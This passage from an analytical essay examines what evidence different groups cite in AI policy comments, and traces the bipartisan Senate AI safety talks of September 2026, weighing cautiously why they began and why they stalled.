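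The 2,664 comments that Tran and colleagues studied give some idea of the evidence each side supplies to federal agencies. Their model implies that a business comment of typical length cites about four sources, while a comment of the same length from a civil society group or a university cites about nine. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses.

The gap was widest for research. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, and civil society groups more than three times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that includes both technical reports and company blogs. Trade associations cited about as much research as businesses but more than three times as many legal sources, so businesses may leave some of the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

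Tran and colleagues see civil society groups as "honest brokers" who widen the range of options before regulators, and businesses as advocates for a particular policy. The citation counts don't fully support this distinction, because the researchers did not examine how commenters used each source. A safety group could cite nine papers that all support the same conclusion. An engineer who describes how her company's product works may also supply useful evidence without citing anything.

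They expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, but found no reliable difference. But when businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of those citations were to preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. The figure was 49 per cent for civil society groups and 39 per cent for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 citations, and peer review is slow for a field that changes this quickly. Still, a regulator who receives a company's preprint may be reading a claim that no independent expert has checked.

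These results concern agencies, not legislators, and don't show whether the citations influenced anyone. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (2025), by Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang, studied citations by think tanks and congressional committees. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, only 5 per cent of the cited papers were cited on both sides of the party divide.

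That figure is hard to interpret because a paper cited by only one document can't appear on both sides. If 90 per cent of papers were cited only once, the overlap could not exceed 10 per cent even if the parties had identical tastes. But we would expect a low overlap if congressional staff trust think tanks that share their politics, as Furnas's surveys found. A safety group that wants both parties to take a finding seriously may need to get it into reports from think tanks aligned with each party.

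AI safety may divide the parties less clearly than other subjects. Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, worked together on an AI bill, and the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. The citation study covered policy in general, so it can't show whether the parties' AI experts read different research.

Companies can also use safety research to argue for voluntary standards instead of binding rules, a practice that Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge criticise in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). A company might show a legislator that its monitoring system catches most dangerous behaviour, then argue that she should leave monitoring to the industry. Even if the result is accurate, that conclusion could be wrong, because the company can drop a voluntary system whenever it wants.

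The same research could support a law requiring such monitoring. OpenAI's proposals in September included both mandatory national requirements and industry-led standards. To decide whether Yew and Judge's criticism applies, a legislator would have to check whether the industry's standards added to the legal duties or replaced them.

### The Senate talks of September 2026

Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. The negotiators were Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and majority leader John Thune.

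LaCasse reports that people familiar with the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. Coxon had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. As in the signalling models, giving up his job made his sincerity more believable, but senators still needed other evidence to judge whether he was right.

The negotiators discussed a "duty of care", which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary would be able to ask companies for proof that they were taking these steps. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

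According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical and said the talks risked letting the industry police itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they wanted federal action on AI safety, but they disagreed about the talks, as they had about the bills in Illinois.

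A day after the first story, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. Hawley and Blumenthal instead pressed for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that President Trump remained opposed to regulation.

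By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the November election. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. In October the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, set out six principles in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). In early December Hashim and colleagues considered three bills serious, and the bill from the talks was not among them, though the lame-duck session was not yet over.

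The public record doesn't show that OpenAI started the talks or that its critics stopped them. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September, urging them to act, and news of the negotiations appeared the next day. The senators must have begun talking before the story came out, so that email can't explain why they started. OpenAI may have lobbied them earlier, or it may have backed a bill they already wanted.

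The collapse is just as hard to explain. Anthropic and the safety groups may have persuaded some Democrats to hold out for a stronger bill, or those Democrats may have reached that view on their own. The president's opposition and the approaching election would have made agreement difficult in any case. Much of what is known about the draft comes from anonymous sources, including a lobbyist, who may have had reasons to slant their accounts.

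Dated drafts and meeting records, which federal lobbying reports do not include, would help to separate these explanations. They could show whether a company's wording appeared in the bill before or after its staff met the senators, and whether any senator changed position after seeing new evidence.
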